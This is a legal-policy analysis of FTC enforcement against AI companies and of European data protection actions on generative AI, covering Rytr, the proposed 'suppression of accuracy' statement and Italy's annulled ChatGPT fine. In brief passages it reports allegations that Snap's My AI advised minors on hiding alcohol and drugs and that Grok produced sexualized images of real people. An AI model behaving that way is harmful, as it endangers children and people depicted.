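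The commissioners reversed the judge, but in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out their order as too vague to enforce. The order had required LabMD to run a reasonable security program without specifying what the company had to do. An order to make a chatbot "reasonably safe" for children could fail for the same reason. An order to run certain tests before each release would be easier to defend in court, but the agency would need someone who knows which tests to require.

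Published cases probably understate the importance of expertise, because FTC staff can drop an investigation without publicity if they can't work out what a model did. The cases that become public are disproportionately those the staff knew how to prove. A lack of expertise may therefore show up less in lost cases than in the mix of cases brought, with many about exaggerated advertisements and few about how models behave.

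### Borrowing expertise

An agency without enough engineers can use other people's tests, as the FTC did in Workado. Universities and campaign groups test chatbots at no cost to the agency, but they usually have access only to the current public version, and a striking failure gets them more attention than a representative sample does. Outside sources can also have a commercial interest, as Tiversa did when it gave the FTC evidence against LabMD. The agency still needs someone who can repeat the test or find any flaw in it before the defendant does.

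EPIC asked the FTC to make Workado submit its accuracy claims to an independent auditor. The agency's proposed order instead required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. Such disclosure takes little work from the FTC and lets competitors and customers look for mistakes. Record-keeping duties can help in a similar way. A 2010 FTC order, for example, required Rite Aid to keep documents that cast doubt on its compliance with the order's data security terms. But disclosure only helps if someone competent reads it, and a developer can hide a bad result among 200 pages of good ones.

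Employees can tell an agency which results to look for. An engineer who knows that a chatbot failed an internal test can save investigators months of reading and explain why the company launched it anyway. But agencies can't count on finding such people, and the defendant will question their motives. In LabMD, an insider's testimony damaged the FTC's case.

The people who know most about the largest models generally work for the companies that build them, or used to and may still own shares. Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, told PopSci that in-house staff would let the FTC use its own knowledge instead of relying on the companies it was supposed to scrutinize. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the argument that agencies short of expertise have to turn to the regulated industry for guidance. Dickinson considers industry influence a reason to distrust new technology-specific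 rules and rely on general law. But a general-law case about whether a chatbot is safe for children may require the same experts, and the agency would have to find some whom the defendant doesn't employ.

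## What the FTC has charged AI companies with

The FTC has brought few cases about AI, and hardly any concern a company that builds large models. In March, TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, counted 13 consumer protection cases involving AI on the agency's website. Apparently no court, commissioner or administrative law judge had decided any of them on the merits. The cases therefore show what the agency was willing to charge and what companies were willing to accept, but they are weak evidence of what Section 5 requires.

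The count depends on how one defines an AI case. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, named Cleo AI among the agency's recent AI actions. Cleo is a cash advance company that agreed to pay $17 million, and he also cited the settlement as an example of subscription enforcement. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) points to a July 2026 settlement with RentGrow over a tenant-screening tool that gave inaccurate results. The table leaves out both because the charges concerned cash advances and background checks, but a broader definition would include them. For each case, the table gives the date the FTC announced or filed its charges.

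| Date | Company | Charge | Sanction | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Amazon (Alexa) | Kept children's voice recordings | $25 million penalty | Children's data |
| December 2023 | Rite Aid | Used face recognition without reasonable checks | Five-year ban on using it | Harmful design or use |
| June 2024 | FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from online stores run with AI | Ban on selling business opportunities, loss of assets | Business-opportunity fraud |
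| July 2024 | NGL Labs | Unfairly marketed an anonymous messaging app to minors | Refunds | Harmful design or use |
| September 2024 | DoNotPay | Called its service a robot lawyer without evidence | $193,000 | False claims about AI |
| September 2024 | Ascend Ecom | Promised passive income from AI-run stores | Ban on selling business opportunities, loss of assets | Business-opportunity fraud |
| September 2024 | Ecommerce Empire Builders | Promised large profits from an "AI-powered" business | Ban on selling business opportunities, loss of assets | Business-opportunity fraud |
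| September 2024 | Rytr | Supplied a tool for writing fake reviews | Ban on review generators, set aside in December 2025 | Harmful design or use |
| April 2025 | Workado | Overstated the accuracy of its AI detector | No payment, duty to hold evidence | False claims about AI |
| August 2025 | Air AI | Misled small businesses about earnings and refunds | Ban on marketing business opportunities | Business-opportunity fraud |
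| May 2026 | Cox Media Group and two partners | Sold an AI "listening" service that did not exist | $930,000 in total | False claims about AI |

Everything-PR's *What Is Operation AI Comply?* also lists settlements with Evolv, which makes security scanners, and Growth Cave, which sold business training.

Of the 13 companies in the table, only Amazon builds general-purpose models, and its case was about voice assistant recordings. The FTC has therefore not publicly charged any developer over what a general-purpose model does. Seven of the 11 cases are about what a seller told customers about the technology or how much money they would make from it.

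The sums are also small. The three cases about false claims for AI products produced a total of $1,123,000. The Amazon Prime settlement was worth more than 2,000 times as much, partly because the subscription statute allows penalties for a first violation and partly because Amazon is much larger.

### Operation AI Comply and its successors

On September 25, 2024, under Lina Khan, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a set of five cases against DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, Rytr and FBA Machine. It had already sued FBA Machine in June.

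Three of the five were old-fashioned business-opportunity schemes. According to the FTC, Ascend charged people tens of thousands of dollars to open stores on sites such as Amazon and Etsy, required them to spend tens of thousands more on stock, and told them that "cutting edge" AI tools would soon earn them thousands of dollars a month. The agency put customers' losses at $25 million or more. Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000, or a finished store for far more. AI was a selling point in these schemes, and the FTC could have brought much the same cases if the sellers had advertised some other way to make money.

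These cases suit the agency in other ways. A judge can compare promised earnings with actual earnings without learning how any software works. At the FTC's request, federal courts halted FBA Machine and Ecommerce Empire Builders and put receivers in charge of them while the cases were pending. The owners later accepted bans and gave up assets to pay for refunds.

The agency's new leaders kept bringing cases of this kind. Air AI advertised a "conversational AI", claiming it could replace human customer service staff. The FTC alleged that small businesses that paid Air AI neither made the promised profits nor got their money back. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026) dates the proposed settlement to March 24, 2026.

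Cox Media Group and two smaller firms told local businesses that their "Active Listening" service could pick up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers, identify people who wanted to buy something, and send them advertisements. They also claimed that these people had consented. In fact, the firms were reselling email lists bought from data brokers, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). The FTC in effect charged Cox with falsely claiming to eavesdrop. Cox will pay $880,000 and its partners $25,000 each, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000* (2026), and the money will go to Cox's customers.

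Republicans and Democrats on the commission have largely agreed about false claims, so the change of leadership has done little to help developers that exaggerate what their products can do. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, voted for the DoNotPay case as a minority commissioner. Workado's file number, 232-3092, indicates that staff opened that investigation in fiscal 2023, under Khan, and it ended in a settlement under Ferguson.

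### Rytr and the question of misuse

The FTC's commissioners split along party lines over Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. One of the assistant's more than 40 functions drafted customer reviews. According to the FTC's complaint, a user could supply very little information and get a review full of specific details the user had never mentioned. Someone who typed "dog shampoo", for instance, might get a paragraph about how it cured a poodle's rash. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

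The FTC charged Rytr with two violations of Section 5. It alleged that Rytr had given subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive other people, which can make a supplier liable for its customers' deception. It also alleged that the review function was unfair because it had little or no legitimate use and was likely to injure consumers who relied on fake reviews.

The two Republican commissioners dissented. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) quotes Ferguson's warning about "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". Melissa Holyoak argued that an unfairness charge needs proof of harm, and that the FTC had only speculation. The final consent order of December 2024 still barred Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials.

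In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel those that unduly burden AI innovation. On December 22 the agency's two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both voted to set the Rytr order aside. Rytr agreed but had not petitioned for it. Hogan Lovells found that the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify the order rather than cancel it.

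Ferguson and Meador gave a legal reason and a policy reason. The legal reason was that the 2024 complaint did not describe a violation. Mufarrige cites three court decisions to show when a supplier is liable for what its customers do. In one, a company gave retailers deceptive price lists, and in another, a company sold a product that was itself unfair. In the third, a watch company knew from complaints that licensees were using its trademark to mislead buyers about where their watches came from. The complaint against Rytr alleged nothing comparable, and it did not claim that Rytr knew or had reason to know that any particular subscriber would break the law. The commissioners argued that if the possibility of misuse were enough for liability, the FTC could also charge the makers of pencils and printers.

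The commissioners rejected the unfairness charge on similar grounds. *No More Rytr's Block* (Advertising Law Updates, 2025) notes that the complaint did not allege that any subscriber had posted a review written by Rytr. Without posted reviews, it was hard to show that substantial injury was likely. The commissioners also thought the complaint ignored the time such a tool can save honest customers.

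The FTC's original case against Rytr has considerable merit. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's tool allegedly made up details about products routinely, so even an honest customer would get a false review unless she corrected it. Rytr could see how many reviews each account generated. Nobody buys tens of thousands of products, so a count that high might have given Rytr reason to know what some subscribers were doing. Section 5 also covers practices likely to cause injury, so the FTC does not have to wait until a fake review has led somebody to buy a bad product.

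The FTC's complaint against Rytr probably still alleged too little, because it did not rule out the possibility that a marketing agency had generated thousands of drafts for real customers to edit. The FTC might have fixed this by alleging what Rytr knew and tracing some reviews to the sites where subscribers posted them. It could also have replaced the order's complete ban with a narrower duty, such as investigating accounts that produced reviews in bulk.

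The policy reason, that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, came from the president's program and isn't an element of a Section 5 violation. It is unclear how much this reason mattered. Ferguson had objected to the case on legal grounds before Trump returned to office, so he wasn't simply following instructions. But without the Action Plan, the agency might have left an old order against a small company alone.

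The Rytr case is the clearest evidence so far that enforcement choices can determine a developer's legal exposure. The product, the complaint and the statute were the same in 2024 and 2025, and no court ruled on any of them in between, but the FTC's majority changed. The stakes were modest, because the order had removed only one of Rytr's 40-odd functions.

The standard that the commissioners endorsed could matter much more to the makers of general-purpose models. If a supplier is liable only when it knows or has reason to know of the misuse, a developer that watches for fraud may expose itself to charges that a competitor avoids by not looking. The developer can reduce this risk by cutting off the fraudsters it finds. Businesses that publish fake reviews can still face charges, whatever their supplier knew. On the day the FTC released Rytr from its order, it sent warning letters to ten companies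 about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews.

### The proposed policy on steering AI outputs

Six months after the Rytr reversal, the commission proposed a theory that would increase developers' legal exposure. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the FTC to explain within 90 days when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems.

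The FTC's argument starts from what AI companies tell their customers. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC quotes Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking". The agency infers from such marketing a promise that the system will try to give the best answer it can. Customers rely on that promise, so a developer that secretly trains its model to pursue another aim may have deceived them. The FTC gives the example of a developer that makes its model correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

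The theory covers deliberate choices, so an ordinary factual mistake by a chatbot would not by itself be a violation. A developer may also give its model other aims if it discloses them in a prominent and lasting way. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), a sentence in the terms of service might not be enough if the marketing still implied that the system simply gives the best answer.

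The FTC applies this argument to Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado passed the law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a revised version that takes effect in January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Suppose a developer sells software that predicts which applicants will make good warehouse workers, and the software scores men higher because supervisors rated men higher in the past. The developer adjusts the scores to narrow the gap, partly to avoid liability in Colorado, and continues to advertise "the most accurate predictions available". Under the FTC's theory, the developer may have deceived the employers who buy the software, and wanting to obey Colorado's law would be no defense.

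Section 5 had the same wording in April 2023, when the FTC under Khan joined three other agencies in pledging to use existing law against discriminatory automated systems. The developer in this example then had reason to worry about leaving the gap alone. Under the 2026 proposal, it would have to worry about closing the gap without saying so, because the agency's concern has shifted from biased results to hidden attempts to fix them. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a developer could correct its software and announce the correction prominently.

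### Objections to the proposal

In a letter submitted by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), twenty-one attorneys general disputed the idea that a model has neutral outputs for a developer to distort. They argued that developers choose the training data, adjust the model afterwards and keep revising it after release. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), made a more technical version of this argument. They said a model that has only learned to predict text is unsuitable for many useful tasks, and the further training that makes it useful involves human judgments throughout. They wrote that one can check whether a single fact in a chatbot's answer is accurate, but they see no clear way to call the chatbot's overall behavior accurate.

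Correcting a bias can also make a system more accurate. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men pursued jobs more aggressively, regardless of their qualifications. An employer looking for the best candidate would want LinkedIn to fix that.

The FTC accepts that developers balance accuracy against brevity, clarity and other goals, and it objects only to aims that users would not expect. But it has not defined where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins, so developers can't easily tell which choices they must disclose.

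The attorneys general and the ACLU also argue that customers expect the products they buy to comply with the law. This seems right for hiring software, since an employer is unlikely to be surprised that its vendor tried to protect it from lawsuits. The FTC offered no evidence that customers expect otherwise. However, it doesn't need to prove that anyone was actually deceived, as Free Press (2026), a media policy group that opposes the proposal, acknowledges.

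An old FTC decision also counts against the proposal. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes a case about International Harvester, whose equipment could spray hot fuel. FTC staff argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The commissioners found the practice unfair but refused to treat mere silence as deception, because the concept would then have almost no limits. Moriarty, a former adviser to Khan, thinks the 2026 proposal depends on a similarly broad implied promise. The FTC could respond that AI companies have made many express claims about accuracy, but this response would help it more against some developers than others.

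Free speech is a serious obstacle to FTC charges when the product is a chatbot. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The three digital rights groups argue that developers make similar choices when they train a model. They ask readers to imagine the FTC ordering a newspaper to carry a disclaimer because it had promised the truth and then let its politics influence its coverage. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that in 2004 the agency declined to pursue Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself.

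Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. Moriarty reads the legal analysis similarly. On this reading, a developer could build a chatbot with liberal views as long as it did not imply that the chatbot had none. But the FTC's examples and its reference to "so-called 'equity'" single out one side of a political dispute, which makes the proposal look less like a neutral rule about advertising.

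The ACLU distinguishes chatbots from software that makes decisions about people. It considers discrimination in hiring or lending to be conduct that governments may regulate, whether a manager or a model makes the decision. If the ACLU is right, the free speech objection is strongest for chatbots that answer political questions, which are not the main focus of Colorado's law. For the hiring tools that the law covers, the better objection is that buyers expect them to be lawful.

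The weakest part of the proposal is its argument for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The FTC concedes that Section 5 does not expressly override any state law and says only that a state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with federal regulation. The attorneys general reply that Congress or the courts must decide preemption, and that an agency can't declare it in a policy statement. There may be no conflict, because a developer could obey Colorado's law and satisfy Section 5 by disclosing what it had done.

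The remaining argument is that Colorado's law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes, even if a company can obey both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could argue that Colorado's law pushes developers toward changes that are hard to disclose fully. Courts have narrowed this doctrine, and Ferguson himself called it "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty observes that the proposal never claims that a particular state law conflicts with Section 5.

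The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to have become final. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC's own list of AI matters showed no final version in mid-November. That list isn't conclusive, because it also lacked the final Cox orders from August. Even a final version would not bind courts or create new duties. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. So far, developers have gained more protection from xAI's lawsuit, in which a federal court temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing either the original law or any amended version.

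The proposal may outlast the dispute with Colorado. Moriarty argues that a later commission could use the same reasoning about implied promises to claim that users expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's, or to have been trained only on lawfully acquired data. Those claims could affect every large developer, so the proposal may help later commissions regulate an industry that this one wanted to spare from regulation.

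### Inquiries into the large developers

The FTC has investigated the largest AI companies more readily than it has charged them. It demanded documents from OpenAI in July 2023, and more than three years later it has announced neither a charge nor the end of the investigation. Its October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic may concern the same questions or different ones.

The agency came closer to bringing a case against Snap, which had added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app Snapchat. In January 2025, shortly before Khan left, the FTC referred a complaint to the Department of Justice, which can bring such cases in court. Neither has published it. Several states later made their own allegations, including that My AI advised users on hiding alcohol and drugs from their parents although Snap had called the chatbot safe.

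Ferguson dissented from the Snap referral, writing that the complaint misread Section 5 and was "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment". Moriarty finds the dissent hard to reconcile with the 2026 proposal, which would apply Section 5 to chatbots based on promises much vaguer than a claim that a product is safe for children. But nobody outside the government can tell whether Ferguson was inconsistent without reading the complaint, which may have alleged much more than false claims about safety.

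In September 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report on chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of a violation. The FTC asked how the companies test for and monitor harm to minors, advertise their chatbots and handle data.

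Companies have to answer the FTC's questions in such a study, but it doesn't require them to change anything. Their answers can give the agency the knowledge it needs for a later case. Mufarrige said the study would make chatbot development more transparent "without depressing innovation". By mid-November 2026, the FTC's list of AI matters included neither a report from the study nor a charge based on it. These studies can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

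### Priorities and missing cases

Mufarrige, one of the FTC's current leaders, calls promoting American AI innovation a top priority. National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's plans for new rules. Without an AI rule to enforce, the FTC will usually collect little money from a company for its first false claim about a model.

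WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, identified the FTC's priorities from its first year under Trump as children's safety, subscriptions and earnings claims, transparent pricing, data brokers and online censorship. AI was not listed separately. The FTC's AI cases fit the list reasonably well. For example, the Air AI case was partly about earnings claims, and the study of companion chatbots is about children.

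The change of leadership most clearly affected the FTC's theories of harm. All three cases in the table that the FTC filed after January 2025 concern claims a company made to customers. The earlier cases also include Rite Aid, NGL and Rytr, in which the FTC challenged how a company designed, used or marketed a product. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but the Rytr reversal and Ferguson's dissent over Snap suggest the same shift.

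The absence of charges against general-purpose developers is harder to explain. Khan's FTC had 18 months after its demand to OpenAI and did not bring a case either, so the current leaders' priorities can't be the whole reason. The staff may have found no violation, found one they could not prove, run out of time, or met resistance from the commissioners. The public record would be the same in each case, but the implications for the next developer that overstates its model's safety would differ.

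It would be easier to tell these explanations apart if the FTC disclosed how many AI investigations it opened, which companies they concerned and why it closed them, but it generally keeps that information secret. Outsiders know something about the dispute over Snap only because a minority commissioner published his objections. The commission has had no minority-party members since March 2025, and they were the people most likely to object publicly when it dropped a case.

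## What European data protection authorities have done about generative AI

European data protection authorities can impose large fines without going to court first. In 2025 they imposed about €1.2 billion under the GDPR, roughly as much as in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026). Fines since the law took effect in May 2018 total €7.1 billion, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed €4.04 billion of that. Very little of this concerns generative AI. The biggest fine of 2025, €530 million against TikTok, and the biggest ever, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, were both for sending Europeans' data abroad unlawfully.

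By September 2026, companies had paid only about €20 million, or 0.4%, of the roughly €4.5 billion in Irish data protection fines, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, so a company facing a billion-euro fine has a strong reason to appeal before paying. The courts may still uphold most of the unpaid amount.

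PPC Land (2026) reports that nearly 40% of the fines announced across Europe since 2018 have been struck down or are still being challenged in court. In one week of March 2026, a Luxembourg court struck down a €746 million fine against Amazon and a Rome court struck down a €15 million fine against OpenAI. The Luxembourg court agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but overturned the fine because the authority had not assessed whether the company was at fault.

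### What the 1.3% fine rate measures

The campaign group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calculated how often cases end in a fine. Its *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) uses the authorities' own statistics for 2018 to 2023. It counts every complaint and every investigation that an authority opened on its own initiative as a case. In Spain, at least, nearly all of these are complaints.

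The share of cases that end in a fine varies widely between countries. Slovakia's authority imposed a fine in 6.84% of its cases and Bulgaria's in 4.19%, compared with 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands. noyb blames a lack of political will, and points out that the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. That is reasonable evidence against the claim that authorities only need more money. But some of the variation has other causes. France imposes few but large fines. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. According to PPC Land, the Portuguese authority attributes the bottleneck to a procedure that requires defendants to submit paper originals and duplicates of their documents.

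Irish law also steers complaints toward settlement, including one about ChatGPT. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train its models. The person was dissatisfied with the answer and complained to the Dutch authority that October. The complaint reached Ireland six months later, and Irish officials wrote to OpenAI in September 2024, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025).

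In October OpenAI sent the complainant a copy of the personal data it held, but the complainant was still dissatisfied. OpenAI then explained that its training data has no index of people, so it could search for an email address but couldn't find every mention of a person. It had not found the complainant's address, and it promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. The Irish authority asked the complainant to reply if they were unhappy with this outcome, and got no response. It therefore treated the complaint as withdrawn and closed the file in May 2025 without deciding whether OpenAI had been entitled to use the data. noyb would count this as a case without a fine.

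The 1.3% figure is the share of files that led to a fine, so it does not measure an AI developer's chance of being fined for breaking the GDPR. If 1,000 people complain about the same chatbot and the authority fines its developer once, the fine rate is 0.1%, even though the only developer involved was fined. Most files concern small matters such as unanswered requests for data or cookie banners, which authorities often settle, whereas a famous chatbot attracts attention from several authorities at once. On the other hand, the rate looks too high because it leaves out violations that nobody complains about. The data also end in 2023, before the main decisions about generative AI.

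For a developer with its European headquarters in Dublin, the share of large Irish inquiries that end in a fine would be a more useful number. Ireland concluded four in 2025, including the TikTok case. That is too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the risk of a fine is far above 1.3% once Ireland has opened a large inquiry. It is harder to estimate whether Ireland will open one.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

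OpenAI had no office in the EU when it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so the one-stop-shop rule didn't apply and each national authority could act for the people in its own country. On March 20, 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Italy's authority, the Garante, read about it in the press and opened an investigation without waiting for a complaint, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

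Ten days after the bug, the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by cutting off Italian users. On April 11 the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take a list of measures, including a publicity campaign to tell Italians how ChatGPT used their data.

Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). These changes are modest, and an age check can be easy to get around. But OpenAI had launched the product without them and made them after losing a national market.

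The Garante brought formal charges against OpenAI in January 2024 and decided the case in November, 19 months after the emergency order. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it and had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began. OpenAI had also told people too little about what it did with their data, had no system for checking users' ages and had failed to run the publicity campaign. The Garante fined it €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

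OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the publicity campaign. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount, which it did that May. On March 18, 2026, three years after the emergency order, the court annulled the whole decision and cancelled the guarantee. OpenAI paid its legal fees and any cost of the guarantee, but no fine.

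Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states also opened investigations in 2023, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set up a task force. The Cross-Border Data Forum article recounts an official from another country saying, shortly after the Italian fine, that their own decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently, but it never did. All these authorities enforced the same regulation against the same product, but only Italy's banned it or imposed a fine. This is good evidence that an authority's choices affect a developer's exposure. What later happened to the fine shows that much also depends on the rules about which authority may decide.

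### Whether a company can change its regulator

OpenAI set up an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland, on March 24, 2023, four days after the bug. It later emailed European users that this company would take over responsibility for their data from February 15, 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* read the change as an effort to reduce friction with regulators. On February 15, the Irish authority formally recognized OpenAI Ireland as OpenAI's establishment in the EU and so became the lead authority. This was less than three weeks after the Garante brought its charges and nearly nine months before the Garante imposed the fine.

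The GDPR has no rule for a case in which the company acquires an EU establishment partway through. The Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which isn't binding but which the judge treated as authoritative guidance. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision. On this reading, the Garante could lawfully begin its case in January 2024 but had to hand it over in February.

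The Garante took a different view. It accepted that Ireland should handle ongoing violations and sent that part of the file to Dublin, but it kept the violations it considered finished. For instance, a failure to report a data breach on time is over once the deadline has passed, and OpenAI had no lead authority when it missed that deadline.

The judge rejected the distinction. The Board had written that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing violations, which implies that it can also arise with finished ones. She also thought that an authority's power to hear a case shouldn't depend on how the violation is classified, because a court would then have to examine the merits before it could decide which authority had that power. Other authorities had already passed their ChatGPT files to Ireland. Because the Italian authority lacked the power to decide the case, she did not consider whether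 OpenAI had broken the law or whether the €15 million fine was fair.

Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the distinction she rejected should decide the matter. An authority leads because the company is established in its country, so if the conduct ended before the company was established in Ireland, it is hard to see what gives the Irish authority the power to punish it. For example, the 72-hour deadline for reporting the data breach passed around March 23, 2023, and OpenAI Ireland did not exist until March 24. The court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it, and Christakis and Monga fear that nobody can now punish such conduct.

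Another example is DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot developer, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up a month before an authority was due to fine it, every pending case would have to stop. A developer could therefore launch without a European office, accept the early orders, and open one in a country of its choice when a fine looked likely.

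The best defence of this outcome is that the GDPR was designed to produce much of it. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the accusations remain intact and that the file only "changes hands". A company also can't escape by opening a nominal office in Dublin, because an establishment requires real activity there. With a single lead authority, a company doesn't have to defend the same product before some thirty regulators. The Board also reasoned that its rule makes it more likely that the authority deciding a case can enforce the result.

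Any national data protection authority in Europe can fine a company that has no office there, but it can't easily collect the money. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face recognition service from photographs it had scraped off the internet. Italy, France and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no European office and doesn't accept that the GDPR applies to it, and it hasn't paid the fines.

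The reply is convincing for continuing practices, such as training new models on Europeans' data, because Ireland clearly has power over them, but it is weaker for the breach. Under the judgment, a national authority may act if the lead authority takes up a matter and then decides not to handle it, so the case could still return to Italy. But Ireland would have to make that decision, and Italian law requires a violation to be punished within five years. Unless something has interrupted that period, it will begin to run out in November 2027 for the earliest violations connected with ChatGPT's launch.

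In June 2026 PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. The Garante does not appear to have announced an appeal, and the Irish authority does not appear to have announced an inquiry into the launch of ChatGPT. The danger that Christakis and Monga describe is therefore more than hypothetical in practice, whatever the correct reading of the law.

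Other Italian rulings have made it harder for companies to get a fine annulled because the Garante acted late. imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) summarizes three Court of Cassation judgments on the Garante's deadlines. The Garante has 120 days to bring charges, but that period starts only when it has definitively established a violation. After it brings charges, its only deadline is the five-year limit. However, a slow case still gives a foreign company with no EU office more time to open one.

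The Garante can avoid the one-stop-shop when it enforces a law other than the GDPR. In November 2026 it fined Meta's Irish company €805 million because the Facebook app, in order to suggest pictures to post, had looked through photos and videos on users' Android phones without their consent, according to Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026). The Garante relied on an article of Italy's Privacy Code that protects information stored on a person's device. The article derives from separate EU rules on electronic communications, to which the GDPR's one-stop-shop doesn't apply. The Garante's choice of statute mattered more here than any change in its priorities could have. The case wasn't about generative AI, but the fine was more than 50 times the one against OpenAI, and an AI assistant that reads files on a phone could fall under the same article.

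### Ireland and Grok

Ireland's authority is the lead regulator for X, the social network that carries the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to permanently stop using the disputed data, and the case ended on that basis in September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before.

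The case took about a month, partly because X gave an undertaking and no judge decided the main question, whether a company may train a model on people's public posts. In April 2025 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into much the same subject. Quinn reports in *Irish Watchdog Probes X Over AI ‘Data Grab’* that the authority is examining whether X lawfully and transparently used personal data in publicly accessible European posts to train Grok.

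The Data Protection Commission opened a further inquiry in February 2026, after reports that users could get Grok to produce sexualized images of real people, including children. It said it would examine whether X had a legal basis for processing the data, had built data protection into the product and had assessed the risks in advance (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It had been in contact with X for some weeks before opening the inquiry, but announced no order to switch the function off.

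Neither inquiry appears to have produced a decision. The 2025 inquiry has lasted about 20 months, roughly twenty times as long as the court case. An inquiry is bound to be slower, because the authority has to establish a violation, hear the company and show its draft decision to the other national authorities, which can object. When several of them objected to an Irish draft about WhatsApp, the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, which required a higher fine, and the Irish authority eventually fined WhatsApp €225 million. The consultation protects people in other countries from a lenient lead authority, but adds months to every serious case.

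In November 2026 the Irish authority again used its quicker method, a direct request to the company. Grok Bot, an AI agent run by X, had been gathering information about third parties, which X used to train models. The authority asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The episode suggests that the authority has some influence over X but less ability to deter it, since X had started using a new source of personal data, which the authority considered a serious concern, despite having been through a court case and being under two inquiries.

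### Meta's pause and DeepSeek's ban

In June 2024, the Irish data protection authority got Meta to pause its plan to train language models on posts that European adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It did so through intensive discussions, without going to court. The authority then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the Board adopted one that December.

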